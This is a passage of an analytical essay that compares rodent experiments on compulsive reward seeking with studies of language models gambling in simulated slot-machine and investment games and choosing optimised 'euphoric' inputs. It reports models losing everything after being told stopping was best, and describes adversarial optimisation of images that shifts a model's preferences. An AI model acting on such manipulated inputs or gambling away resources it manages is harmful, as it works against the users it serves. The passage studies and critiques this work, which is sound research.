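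In the prelimbic cortex, however, mice that had only received the shocks had the same sluggish neurons as the persistent mice. The sluggishness Chen and colleagues found may therefore have been a result of enduring shocks, not the reason some rats endured them. If so, their laser experiments would still show that activity in the prelimbic cortex can restrain cocaine seeking, but not that a natural lack of activity makes some rats persist.

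To test whether the orbitofrontal cortex affected persistence under shock, Pascoli and colleagues gave 16 mice a modified receptor there that quiets neurons in response to a particular drug. With the drug, only 5 of the mice persisted. In a later round without it, 14 did. More mice might have persisted in the second round because they were used to the shocks, but 5 of 16 is also well below the 23 of 34 that persisted in the original group.

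In 2018 the same laboratory, led by Christian Lüscher, narrowed its search to the pathway from the orbitofrontal cortex to the dorsal striatum. Nature News' *Brain circuits of compulsive drug addiction identified* (2018) reports that about 60% of the mice kept pressing despite the shocks, and that the connections along this pathway were stronger in those mice than in the ones that stopped. Silencing the pathway with light made persistent mice stop, but they started again when the light went off. When the researchers used stimulation to weaken the connections, persistent mice became less willing to risk a shock. Strengthening the connections made mice that had stopped start pressing again. These changes in behaviour lasted six days.

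### What makes the causal claim persuasive

A researcher can make a rat press a lever less often by damaging its brain in many different places, or by making it ill. An intervention that changes behaviour is therefore weak evidence of compulsion by itself. The table lists features that strengthen these experiments and would also strengthen an intervention on a language model.

| Feature | What might be wrong without it |
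|---|---|
| Some animals persist and others stop before anyone intervenes. | The intervention may create a new behaviour that has little to do with the original one. |
| The intervention changes something that differed between those animals. | It may override the real cause of persistence without touching it. |
| It works in both directions. | Any general disruption could reduce lever pressing. |
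| Controls deal with movement, pain and ordinary reward. | The animal may be sluggish, numb or uninterested. |
| The difference is tied to the animal's history. | It may be a fixed trait, such as boldness, that was there before the animal had any reward. |

The experiments that strengthen one set of connections are particularly useful because they can make a mouse accept shocks it had been avoiding. That is much harder to explain than a mouse no longer pressing a lever after part of its brain is silenced, which could happen for many reasons.

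Sessions without shocks show whether stimulation makes an animal clumsy or less interested in the reward, since either effect should make it press less even when pressing is safe. Chen and colleagues found no such change, and strengthening the orbitofrontal pathway in mice didn't affect unpunished pressing either.

Harada, Pascoli and colleagues (2021), in *Corticostriatal Activity Driving Compulsive Reward Seeking*, tested whether the timing of the intervention mattered. Their mice worked for dopamine stimulation in a task like Chen and colleagues', where the seeking lever withdrew once the reward was available. When the researchers silenced neurons in the dorsal striatum for four seconds around that moment, persistent mice completed fewer trials under the threat of shock. The same silencing at the start of a trial had no effect, so general sluggishness is unlikely to explain the drop.

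To measure pain, Pascoli and colleagues timed how long mice took to pull their tails out of hot water. Persistent mice were as quick as the others. The drug that quieted the orbitofrontal cortex didn't change the time in the nine mice it had switched from persisting to stopping. This rules out general numbness, though a mouse could feel pain normally and still be less afraid of a possible shock.

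The link to the animals' history is the weakest part of the case. Researchers measured the neurons and connections in brain slices after the punishment sessions, so the measurements don't show what the same animals' brains were like before training. Some evidence suggests that persistence develops, however. The laser came on five seconds after a mouse earned it. In early sessions, the mice that would later persist pressed the lever during this delay no more than the others did, but they pressed it increasingly as the sessions went on. Nature News notes that differences in wiring from before the training might still explain why only some mice changed.

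Experiments on serotonin, another chemical messenger, link compulsive seeking more strongly to a history of drug use. Everitt describes rats that had taken similar total amounts of cocaine. About 20% kept seeking it despite shocks, and those rats had much lower serotonin activity in the prefrontal cortex. Lowering serotonin in rats that had used cocaine only briefly and were not yet compulsive increased their seeking under punishment. In rats that had become compulsive after long use, citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the effect of serotonin, reduced seeking under punishment.

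### Too little activity or too much

Chen and colleagues trace persistence to too little activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex, whereas Pascoli and colleagues trace it to too much activity in another. In *The transition to compulsion in addiction*, Lüscher, Robbins and Everitt (2020) compare the two accounts, in which either the prefrontal cortex loses control over a habit or signals from the cortex become stronger and drive the behaviour. They suggest that distinguishing between seeking a drug and taking it may help to reconcile the accounts, since the brain may control these stages differently.

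Chen and colleagues punished seeking and Pascoli and colleagues punished taking, but this does not seem to explain their different results. When Harada and colleagues punished seeking, they again found stronger connections from the orbitofrontal cortex in persistent mice, and no difference in the pathway from the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the prelimbic area. They also found no change in a pathway from the motor cortex that researchers associate with habits, which does not fit well with the view that compulsion is a habit that has escaped control. They accept that weaker restraint by the prelimbic cortex could still contribute. Animals may come to persist in more than one way. For instance, Seiler, Cosme and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine signaling in the dorsomedial striatum promotes compulsive behavior*, trace the emergence of punishment resistance in mice to dopamine in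 another part of the striatum.

The same region can also have opposite effects in different tests. Stefanik, Moussawi and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic inhibition of cocaine seeking in rats*, trained rats to take cocaine and then stopped supplying it until they stopped seeking it. When the researchers tried to revive the behaviour, silencing the prelimbic cortex reduced cocaine seeking. In Chen and colleagues' rats, which faced shocks, silencing the same region had increased cocaine seeking. Either test alone could easily have led researchers to conclude, wrongly, that the prelimbic cortex restrains cocaine seeking in general or that it promotes it in general.

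### Compulsion or the value of the reward

These experiments come closer than the shock tests to answering Hogarth, but they don't rule out his explanation. Two findings count against it, because mice that valued the reward much more should have worked harder for it. Before the shocks began, Pascoli and colleagues made the mice work harder and harder for each reward, and the mice that later persisted gave up at about the same point as the others. The laboratory found the same in a later group of 98 mice.

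The other finding is that the interventions had no effect without shocks. This is slightly less convincing than it looks, because the sessions limited how many rewards an animal could earn. A rat that would take 50 doses if it could will still take all 30 it is allowed, even if it comes to value cocaine a little less. But Chen and colleagues also measured how quickly the rats started pressing and how often they pressed, which the limit doesn't affect in the same way, and saw no change.

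Harada and colleagues themselves interpret the results differently. They recorded a burst of activity in the dorsal striatum when the seeking lever withdrew. Once the shocks began, the burst faded in mice that stopped, but not in mice that persisted. The burst was also larger in the persistent mice before they had received any shocks, although this comparison involved only 12 mice. Harada and colleagues think the burst reflects the value of the reward, and that persistent mice perceive the punishment as well as the others do. If they are right, silencing the pathway may stop a mouse from risking shocks by making the reward seem less valuable.

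A similar doubt applies to the prelimbic cortex, which is involved in fear as well as in decisions. Chen and colleagues leave open whether stimulating it works through emotional learning or a more cognitive process. The laser might have restored the rats' self-control or made the shocks more frightening.

Testing a second reward would help to distinguish these possibilities. Suppose a mouse will accept shocks for dopamine stimulation and, when hungry, for food. If silencing the pathway makes it give up both, it has probably become more sensitive to shocks in general. If it gives up only the stimulation, the researchers could offer it a free choice between the two, with the pathway silenced and with it active. A shift towards food when the pathway is silenced would suggest that silencing had lowered the value of the stimulation. If the choice stayed the same, that would be strong evidence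 against Hogarth's explanation.

Offering a second reward would also answer Ahmed's objection that the animals lacked a choice, since these experiments gave them no attractive alternative to the reward that brought the shocks. If an intervention changes how an animal behaves when it has nothing else to do, we may still not know whether the animal was ever unable to stop.

The results from dopamine stimulation may also not fully apply to drugs, since a laser acts faster and more selectively than cocaine. In *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues (2022) tested cocaine and again found that only a fraction of mice kept taking it when they risked a shock. Those mice had the same signs of stronger connections in the dorsal striatum. This makes it more likely that the pathway matters for drugs, but the evidence is correlational, as it was in the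 first mice.

### Brain stimulation in people

Chen and colleagues suggested that stimulating the prefrontal cortex might treat compulsive drug use in people. Transcranial magnetic stimulation can do this without surgery by applying a magnetic field from outside the head. UCSF's *Laser light zaps away cocaine addiction* (2013) reported that Antonello Bonci, who led the rat study, planned trials giving people addicted to cocaine a few sessions a week.

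In a small Italian pilot trial published in 2016, people who received magnetic stimulation had more cocaine-free urine tests than people who received medication for their symptoms. But the participants knew which treatment they were getting, and hope alone can help someone stay off a drug for a while. Later trials comparing real stimulation with a sham version have had mixed results.

The treatment differs from the rat experiment in ways that make either outcome hard to interpret. A magnetic coil affects a much larger area of the brain than a laser aimed at neurons with a light-sensitive protein. Chen and colleagues stimulated only rats that had persisted under shock, and the stimulation helped only while the shocks continued. A trial that recruits people by diagnosis will probably include some who would respond to a penalty. It also usually measures how much cocaine people take or crave,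 not whether they take it despite a particular penalty.

A treatment could therefore succeed in such a trial by making cocaine less appealing. *rTMS-Induced Changes in Glutamatergic and Dopaminergic Systems*, a review of magnetic stimulation for stimulant addiction, describes an experiment in which electrical stimulation of the prefrontal cortex reduced rats' motivation to take cocaine and their response to cues for it. A treatment that did the same in people would be welcome, but it wouldn't show that they had been taking cocaine compulsively.

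## Language models in gambling games: what they did

The brain experiments on rats and mice set out to explain behaviour such as an animal continuing to press a lever despite being shocked. The closest equivalent in language models is betting until the money is gone, which Lee and colleagues have studied in more detail than anyone else.

Each model started with $100 and played a simulated slot machine that paid three times the bet 30% of the time, so a $10 bet returned $9 on average. Before every decision, the prompt showed the balance and the history of the game, and the model could bet again or stop and keep what it had. Every bet was $10 in half of the games, and in the other half the model chose any amount from $5 up to its whole balance.

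The prompt could also include any of five optional sentences: an instruction for the model to set itself a target, an instruction to maximise its reward, a hint at a hidden pattern, the payout, and the win rate. Lee and colleagues ran 50 games with each of the 32 possible combinations under each kind of betting, for a total of 3,200 games per model.

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed $10 bets | Bankrupt, free bets | Bets per game, free | Total staked per game, free |
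|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 5.5 | $128 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 7.6 | $82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 3.9 | $177 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 27.5 | $483 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 28.5 | $570 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | 7.7 | $182 |

All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so these figures may not describe the models people use now.

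Every model went bankrupt more often when it could choose its bets, partly because the fixed bets were small. A player staking $10 at a time has to place at least ten bets to lose $100, and the models stopped after two to nine on average. A model that could choose its bets could lose everything on one spin. Of Gemini's 769 bankruptcies, 320 came on the first bet. Those games ended before there was any loss to chase, so a bankruptcy doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to stop.

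### Freedom or bigger bets

Lee and colleagues ran more games, with the same limit for both groups, to separate the effect of choosing bets from the effect of their size. At a limit of $70, for example, one group had to bet $70 each time and the other could bet anything up to $70. The researchers tested three models at four limits, with all five optional sentences in the prompt and 50 games per group. The models that could choose their bets went bankrupt more often in all 12 comparisons, and in ten of them the difference was too large to put down to chance.

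The models went bankrupt more often when they could choose their bets, even though they bet less each time. At the $70 limit, Gemini averaged $48 a bet when it could choose and went bankrupt in 62% of games, compared with 20% when it had to bet the full amount. It also played about twice as many rounds when it could choose. The two GPT models are harder to interpret because they often declined to play at all when the fixed bet was large, which meant they couldn't go bankrupt in those games. GPT-4o-mini bet in only 36% of the games with a fixed $70 stake.

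The result also depended on the prompt. Without the optional sentences, two of the three models never went bankrupt at any limit, whether or not they could choose their bets. Across both kinds of prompt, letting the models choose their bets led to more bankruptcies in 14 of 24 comparisons, fewer in two, and no difference in eight.

Another experiment, on LLaMA alone, added one freedom at a time.

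| What LLaMA could do | Bankrupt | Average bet | Bet again after a first loss | Rounds per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet a fixed $70 or stop | 2% | $68 | 18% | 1.0 |
| Choose one amount, up to $70, for the whole game | 5% | $37 | 45% | 1.9 |
| Choose a new amount each round, up to $70 | 85% | $31 | 100% | 15.9 |
| Choose a new amount each round, up to $100 | 80% | $31 | 100% | 15.1 |

LLaMA's bankruptcy rate rose from 5% to 85% when it could change its bet from round to round. Lee and colleagues conclude that it went bankrupt because it kept betting after losses, not because its bets were large. The last two columns support this conclusion.

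The model may have kept betting partly because it could choose smaller bets. A player who loses a fixed $70 bet has $30 left and can continue only by staking all of it. A player who can choose a new amount can continue with $5. Someone who would refuse to stake $30 at once might agree to stake $5 several times, and lose the $30 anyway. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that had chosen $37 could usually afford to bet the same amount again, yet it stopped more than half the time. Being asked for a new amount each round might also encourage a model to name one instead of stopping. Whatever the cause, this result is the study's best evidence of a model that keeps going, and it comes from one model with eight billion weights, which is very small by current standards.

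The effect of free betting didn't fully carry over to a second game, in which the model either invested money in one of three risky options or took a safe exit that ended the game. For LLaMA and Gemma, the two models with openly available weights, each risky option lost 10% on average, and the options differed only in how much the result varied. The riskiest had a 10% chance of paying nine times the investment. The size of the limit mattered most in this game. With fixed investments, the average bankruptcy rate across the six models rose from 5.8% at a limit of $10 to 46.5% at $70. Letting the models choose the amount mostly made the games longer.

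Asking the model to set itself a target had a larger effect in this game. Averaged over the six models, it roughly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19% to 36%. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 16% to 50%, while Gemma's hardly changed.

### A constant bet that counts as loss chasing

Lee and colleagues also scored the models' betting with three indicators based on the share of the balance bet in each round. That share is $r_t = b_t / B_t$, where $b_t$ is the bet in round $t$ and $B_t$ is the balance just before it.

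*Betting aggression* is the average share over the $n$ bets in a game:

$$I_{BA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} r_t$$

*Extreme betting* is the proportion of bets that put at least half the balance at stake:

$$I_{EC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} \mathbf{1}[r_t \ge 0.5]$$

*Loss chasing* is the average proportional rise in the share after a loss, with a fall counted as zero. If $L$ is the set of lost rounds that the model followed with another bet,

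$$I_{LC} = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{t \in L} \max\left(0, \frac{r_{t+1} - r_t}{r_t}\right)$$

The loss-chasing measure is flawed because it can give a positive score to a player who never raises the bet. Suppose a player starts with $100 and bets $10 every round. The first bet is 10% of the balance. If it loses, the balance falls to $90 and the next $10 bet is 11.1% of it. The share has risen by a ninth, so the player scores 0.11 for loss chasing. To score zero, the player would have to cut the next bet to $9.

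A player who never changes their bet scores higher if the bet is larger. LLaMA's average free bet was $20, and a player who always bet $20 would go from betting 20% of the balance to betting 25% after losing the first round, for a score of 0.25. LLaMA's average score on the slot machine, across fixed and free games, was 0.17. LLaMA may have raised its bets, but we can't conclude that from the score alone.

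Lee and colleagues do correct for this in their experiments on the models' internal states, by first removing the part of the betting share that the balance and the round number predict. The simplest correction for the behavioural score would be to check whether the dollar bet rises after a loss, and whether it rises more than after a win.

They also searched the models' written reasoning for phrases such as "recover" and "win back". This language became more common with free betting in five of the six models. But a reply can mention recovering losses while arguing against it. One of the paper's own examples of the loss-recovery theme is a GPT-4.1-mini reply that mentions the temptation to bet more, then warns that "increasing bets rapidly can lead to depleting funds if losses continue." The keyword search would still count this reply, and people haven't checked how well the search rules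 work.

### When large bets make sense

Betting half of one's money on a losing game can be the best choice for someone who wants to reach a particular sum.

Suppose a player has $100 and cares only about reaching $200. In the 1960s, the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage showed that when the odds are against the player, no strategy gives a better chance than *bold play*, which means staking just enough to reach the target with one win, or everything if that isn't enough. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2018) describes this result and its extension to games where a win pays more than the stake. The slot machine pays three times the stake, so a player needs to win one time in three to break even. Players win only 30% of the time, so the theorem applies.

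The bold player first stakes $50, since a win would bring a profit of $100. If that loses, the player stakes the remaining $50, and a win makes $150. From there, a $25 bet is enough to reach the target. Writing $Q(x)$ for the chance of reaching $200 from $x$ dollars,

$$Q(100) = 0.3 + 0.7\,Q(50), \qquad Q(50) = 0.3\,Q(150)$$

The same calculation for the later bets gives $Q(150) \approx 0.70$. So $Q(50) \approx 0.21$ and $Q(100) \approx 0.447$, a 44.7% chance of doubling the money.

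Now suppose the player bets $10 each time until reaching $200 or going broke. If $h_k$ is the chance of success with $k$ ten-dollar units left, then

$$h_k = 0.3\,h_{k+2} + 0.7\,h_{k-1}, \qquad h_0 = 0, \quad h_{20} = h_{21} = 1$$

(There are two end values because a win at $190 takes the player to $210.) Solving this gives $h_{10} \approx 0.255$, a 25.5% chance.

The cautious-looking strategy loses much more because it stakes more in total, and players lose an average of a tenth of what they stake. On average, the bold player places about 2.3 bets, stakes $106 in total and loses about $11. The $10 player places about 48 bets, stakes around $480 and loses about $48.

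This makes the study's measures of bankruptcy, loss chasing and extreme betting hard to interpret, because a bold player, who follows the best possible strategy, would look like a problem gambler on all three. A bold player trying to double $100 goes bankrupt 55% of the time, more often than five of the six models did with free bets. After losing the first $50, the player's share of the balance at stake rises from 50% to 100%, which scores 1.0 for loss chasing. Both bets also count as extreme.

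Most of the models weren't playing boldly. Every bold bet has at least a 30% chance of ending the game, because either a win reaches the target or a loss takes everything. The average game therefore can't last more than 3.3 bets, whatever the target is. Gemini came close, with 3.9 bets a game, and staking the whole $100 on the first spin is exactly what a bold player would do to reach $300. But Claude and LLaMA placed about 28 bets each and staked roughly five times as much as a bold player would to double the money. Other strategies can do as well as bold play, but none of them could involve staking more than about $106 on average, given the machine's house edge.

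In LLaMA's other experiment, which limited bets to $70, it went bankrupt in 85% of games, after about 16 bets averaging $31. The limit doesn't explain the difference either, since a bold player aiming for $200 never needs to stake more than $67.

Bold play also requires a fixed target. When Lee and colleagues asked for a target in the investment game, the models often raised it during play. On a strict count, the four commercial models did this in about a third of games, and LLaMA and Gemma in about a quarter to a third. Some of these changes may be reasonable, but raising a target after reaching it is hard to defend. When Lee and colleagues counted only those cases, the four commercial models still raised their targets more often with the target instruction than without it. This is closer to the behaviour of a gambler who can't leave while winning than anything in the bankruptcy figures.

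### An example to copy

Lee and colleagues tested whether the models were copying the prompt by adding a short worked example in which a player either bet cautiously or raised the stakes. If the models were copying, they should have gone bankrupt more often after seeing the player raise the stakes.

This happened clearly in only one of six comparisons among the three commercial models tested. When Gemini was free to choose its bets, it went bankrupt in 21% of games after the cautious example and 52% after the escalating one. Part of that difference may come from a mistake in the examples, which overstated the balance after a win and so made escalating look more profitable.

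One in six is weaker evidence against copying than it sounds, because four of the other five comparisons involved the GPT models, which almost never went bankrupt with either example. Two of those four had no bankruptcies at all, so there was very little to compare. LLaMA provides better evidence, because with free bets it went bankrupt in about 82% of games after either example. This strongly suggests that its betting doesn't depend on the example it sees.

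However, LLaMA could still have been copying its own earlier bets, which each prompt listed. The share of its balance that it bet rose during a game, more steeply when it could choose the bet size than when the size was fixed. The rise could be due to copying or to the losses, and the study doesn't separate the two.

### Telling the models to stop

The models may not have known that they were playing a losing game. Three-quarters of the slot-machine prompts left out the win rate or the payout, so a model couldn't calculate its expected loss from the instructions.

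In the four models Lee and colleagues analysed, the bankruptcy rate with free bets was slightly lower, by about five to eight percentage points, when the prompt gave both the win rate and the payout. They compared prompts with the same number of optional sentences, because prompts with more of them generally led to more bankruptcies.

They then told the models much more explicitly, at a limit of $70, that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping immediately would maximise it.

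| Model | Bankrupt without the message (fixed, free) | Bankrupt with the message (fixed, free) | Gap without and with the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 6%, 82% | 7%, 47% | 76 and 40 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12%, 32% | 0%, 2% | 20 and 2 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1%, 15% | 1%, 0% | 14 points and about zero |

For Gemini and Gemma, the message almost eliminated the problem. It may have given them new information, or it may have worked as a request to stop. Giving the odds alone had a limited effect, which suggests that the models needed the conclusion stated, but the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different prompts and limits. Either way, betting that stops after one sentence of advice is poor evidence of compulsion. On Watson's distinction it would be closer to weakness, since an ordinary reminder was enough to stop it.

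LLaMA is the most interesting case in the study because it lost everything in nearly half of the games with free bets after being told that stopping was best. But a small model might fail to apply what it has read. Nobody asked LLaMA to advise another player in the same position, which would have helped to rule this out.

The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this experiment, with or without the message. Yet at the same $70 limit, with free bets and all five optional sentences in the prompt, they had gone bankrupt in 40% and 56% of games. Their gambling evidently depended heavily on what else was in the prompt.

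GPT-4o-mini is sensitive to wording in other risky choices. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models choose a gamble more often when the options describe losses than when they describe equivalent gains. When the models had some information available to read first, this effect varied with the exact sentences by 35 to 48 percentage points in GPT-4o-mini and by up to 20 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Lee and colleagues varied the optional sentences extensively, but they started every slot-machine game from the same basic text.

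### A casino in the first line

That text opens with the statement that the model is playing a slot machine at a casino, and it reports losing streaks with lines such as "Currently 4 consecutive losses." These details would make a very good opening for a story about a man losing his savings. Removing a worked example leaves them in place, so the copying test provides very little evidence about whether the model is role-playing.

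Models also went bankrupt in the investment game, which has no casino. This is some evidence that the word "casino" alone doesn't explain the bankruptcies. But a game that offers a 10% chance of nine times the money and a 90% chance of nothing can still prompt a model to imitate a gambler, even if it's called an investment.

*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) is the closest to an independent replication, and it shows how much a persona can change the betting. GPT-4.1 played simulated slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person, for up to 50 rounds per session, and could stop at any point. It played an average of 1.1 rounds as the rich person, 7.8 as the middle-income person and 37.4 as the poor person. The order was the same on all three machines. One broke even, one lost the player 30 cents per dollar, and one became more favourable to the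 player after losses.

This result seems to support role play strongly, but the characters also came with different instructions and different amounts of money. The rich person had $10,000 and the goal of preserving it, while the poor person had $50 and the goal of taking "calculated risks" to improve matters. Dubedy connects the result with prospect theory, which holds that people take more risks when they see themselves as losing, and correctly points out that the prompt didn't specify anything like a 34-fold difference in the length of play. But a model that was only following instructions would leave a slot machine at once if told to avoid unnecessary risk, and stay if told to take risks. Giving all three characters the same balance and no goal would isolate the effect of the character itself.

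The model also reported an emotion and a strategy in each round, and the two often didn't match. When playing the poor person on the losing machine, it described itself as both cautious and risk-seeking in the same round 302 times. Dubedy suspects that it first chose how to play and then added a plausible feeling. This is another reason to give little weight to anguished remarks in the reasoning of a model that is losing.

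Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, adapted a classic experiment on people who keep putting money into a failing project because they chose it. They had OpenAI's o4-mini choose one of two company divisions to invest in, told it how that division had done, and then asked it to divide $20 million between the two. The model gave its chosen division an average of $14.41 million when it had done well but only $4.65 million when it had done badly, which is the opposite of how people in this situation tend to respond.

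The result changed when Barkett and colleagues gave the model a more detailed part. It was now a finance executive who had championed the failing division for over twenty years, had stock options tied to it, and was going through a divorce with a child's tuition to pay. The model put 69% of a new $50 million budget into the failing division on average. The stock options gave this executive a selfish reason to do so, which muddies the comparison, but the model's own default was clearly not to throw good money after bad. (A character wasn't always necessary. When two copies of the model made the decision together as equals, they put more into the failing division in 99% of cases.)

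Neither study used Lee and colleagues' six models or their game, so neither can show that LLaMA was imitating a gambler. They show that a model can chase losses or stop betting after them, depending on the role the prompt gives it. Testing whether this explains LLaMA's behaviour would require rerunning the slot machine game with many different roles and with text that doesn't mention a casino or announce losing streaks.

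### How much of the definition the games tested

The games in which the model could choose a new bet amount each round tested persistence. In these games, LLaMA always bet again after a first loss, and in most of them it kept betting until it had nothing left.

The experiments were a much weaker test of whether the models treated the loss as something they otherwise avoid. The games with a fixed stake give some indirect evidence. GPT-4o-mini agreed to bet in 98% of games when the stake was $30 but in only 36% when it was $70, and it never bet again after losing $70, so it seems to have treated a large loss as something to avoid. But nobody gave the models the same loss in a task unrelated to betting, so we can't tell how strongly a particular model avoids losing imaginary dollars in general, and LLaMA may not avoid it at all.

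A strong preference for betting also remains possible, because the only alternative to another bet was to stop and keep the balance, and the models had nothing else to do and nothing to spend it on. Ahmed found the same problem with rats in bare cages.

The explicit message about stopping tested whether ignorance explained the behaviour, and the results differed between models. Instruction-following remains a serious alternative explanation. Two of the optional sentences told the model to set and follow a target or to maximise its reward, and both raised the bankruptcy rate in games with free bets. Pooled over four models, 11.5% of these games ended in bankruptcy when the prompt had none of the optional sentences, and 59% did when it had all five. A model that keeps playing because it hasn't reached the target it was told to pursue is arguably following its instructions, even if it does so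 badly.

The models could not have formed a habit by playing this game, because their weights did not change from one game to the next. For the same reason, nothing in these experiments corresponds to the rats' weeks of exposure to cocaine.

### Newer models

*Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) compared four OpenAI models on choices between a gamble and a sure outcome. GPT-4.1, the newest of them, gambled the most, whether the choice involved gains or losses. Gambling didn't rise steadily from older to newer models, since GPT-3.5 gambled more than GPT-4 and GPT-4o when there was something to gain. Choosing to gamble more often also doesn't show that a model is unable to stop.

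Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested more recent models at poker, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model first played 30 sessions of 100 hands against copies of itself. Each had a consistent style, but the styles were quite different from one another. GPT-5.4 chose to enter about 45% of hands, while the three most cautious models entered between 18% and 23%. Most of the models kept much the same style when they played against each other, as one would expect of a standing disposition, at least within poker.

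GPT-5.4's willingness to bet wasn't obviously a fault. It won 31% of all hands at the mixed tables, the most of any model, compared with an equal share of about 17%. Well-judged aggression helps a player win at poker, whereas every bet on the slot machine loses money on average.

Rong and colleagues then made playing more expensive by raising the forced bets at the start of each hand from a maximum of 10 chips to 200, while each player still began with 1,000. Most models entered fewer hands, though Gemini hardly changed. In another test they gave one player fewer chips than the rest. Most of the models became more cautious, whereas a gambler chasing losses might be expected to take wilder risks when short of money.

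That is encouraging, and these models are far more capable than the ones that went bankrupt on the slot machine. But Rong and colleagues started the player short of chips with a smaller stack, so these games don't show what the newer models would do after a long run of their own losses.

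## Models given addiction-like behaviour by training or by optimised inputs

Some researchers search for inputs that a model prefers to almost anything else, and others train a model until its choices change. Either method might be a model's equivalent of a rat's weeks of exposure to cocaine.

### Measuring what a model prefers

In *AI Wellbeing*, an April 2026 study, Ren, Li and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, searched for such inputs. (The study shares its title with the 2025 paper on dispositionalism.) They asked whether models that sound happy when thanked and hurt when berated are only mimicking people. They measured what they call functional wellbeing, which is how consistently a model treats some experiences as good for it and others as bad, and left open whether models feel anything.

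Their basic measurement is a forced choice. As Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, explains, they gave a model two transcripts, formatted as though it had taken part in both conversations, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They collected choices like this from 56 models, for images and sounds as well as conversations, and worked out the scores that best fit each model's choices. Each experience has an average score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and in the standard form of this method the chance that the model prefers A to B is

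$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored coding at +0.70 and tedious tasks at −0.33. If both had a spread of 1, it would choose the coding about 77% of the time. Its worst experience was a user trying to talk it out of its safety rules, at −1.63, which was lower than a user in crisis, at −1.34.

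The researchers compared these scores with two other measures. They asked models to rate single experiences from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy), and they gave models a function that ended the conversation. Models tended to end conversations they scored badly, though this link was much stronger in some models than others.

### Why agreement is weak evidence against mimicry

Ren and colleagues argue that the models' expressions of pleasure and pain reflect something real, because the measures agree with one another, and more closely in larger models. If models produced happy and sad language at random, the measures should not agree.

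The ratings and the forced choices agree only moderately. Williams reports an average correlation of 0.47 between them across 42 models. With a correlation of that size, one measure accounts for about 22% of the variation in the other, although both come from asking the model how happy something made it.

A more serious problem is that good mimicry is consistent. An actor playing a man who hates his job will complain about it, rate it two out of seven and leave early. We would expect a larger model to play the Assistant more consistently than a smaller one, so agreement between such measures that grows with model size fits role play as well as it fits wellbeing. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers say models may behave this way because of their training.

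Williams suggests a simpler explanation for the models' use of the stop button. A model's learned judgement that a topic is inappropriate might cause it both to end the conversation and to say that the conversation made it sad. He gives more weight to the researchers' readout, which was trained on the hidden states of 12 open models. It predicted the models' choices with 82.9% accuracy, nearly as well as the fitted scores (84.6%). But the researchers did not steer along the direction the readout used, so they don't know whether that direction affects what a model chooses.

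The agreement does show that the choices aren't noise. Calling them preferences is reasonable, as long as the word leaves open whether they belong to a character.

### Inputs built to please

Ren and colleagues then tested how strong these preferences could get. A model receives an image as a grid of numbers, so a computer can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the model's choice. The researchers started from random static and repeatedly changed every pixel in the direction that made the model more likely to prefer the image. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the study, follows this process for Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, an open model that accepts images. The image's score began near −2, passed that of the best ordinary image after about 75 steps and levelled off near +4.5. People see only coloured noise in the result, but models described kittens, baby pandas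 and a Buddha in a garden.

The researchers call these inputs *euphorics*. When they mixed images with 644 written descriptions of events, the euphoric images ranked above at least 97% of the descriptions and above a cure for cancer. They also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, to produce euphoric text. One example describes sunlight through leaves, fresh bread and soft grass under bare feet.

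The method for making the images comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. A model that prefers static to a cure for cancer seems to be making a similar error. It may not like static, and may just be responding to this static as if it were a picture of kittens.

Against this, the researchers point to effects they didn't optimise for. They used only forced choices to make the images, yet the model's ratings of its own happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7 and its replies became more cheerful. Its performance on standard tests of ability hardly changed, so the images hadn't simply confused it. But we'd expect this if the model took the static for kittens, just as a person who hallucinated kittens might report a better mood, write more warmly and do arithmetic as well as ever.

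An image optimised for one model has little or no effect on another. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* interprets this as a sign that the images act on each model's own preferences, since ordinary adversarial images often fool several networks. The result could equally mean that each network has its own vulnerabilities.

An agent can prefer an input even if that input exploits a flaw. Lenoir and colleagues' rats, for example, preferred calorie-free saccharin, but nobody concluded that they were addicted to it.

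Anyone can read the euphoric text, so it can't be a visual trick, but it could still be imitation. It mentions bare feet, which a model doesn't have, but we would expect a system that predicts human writing well to produce something like this when rewarded for describing bliss.

### Choosing euphorics again and again

The Center for AI Safety's summary of *AI Wellbeing* says that euphorics can cause "addiction-like behavior". In one experiment, a model had four options, each leading to a different pool of images: euphoric images, pleasant ordinary images, unpleasant ordinary images, and images optimised to be as unappealing as possible. The model had to try every option in the first four rounds and could then choose freely. In games of 100 rounds, euphoric images made up 61% of the choices for Qwen 2.5 VL 32B, 78% for Qwen 3 VL 32B and 82% for Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, according to *AI “Euphorics”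 Experiments*. Choosing at random would give 25%.

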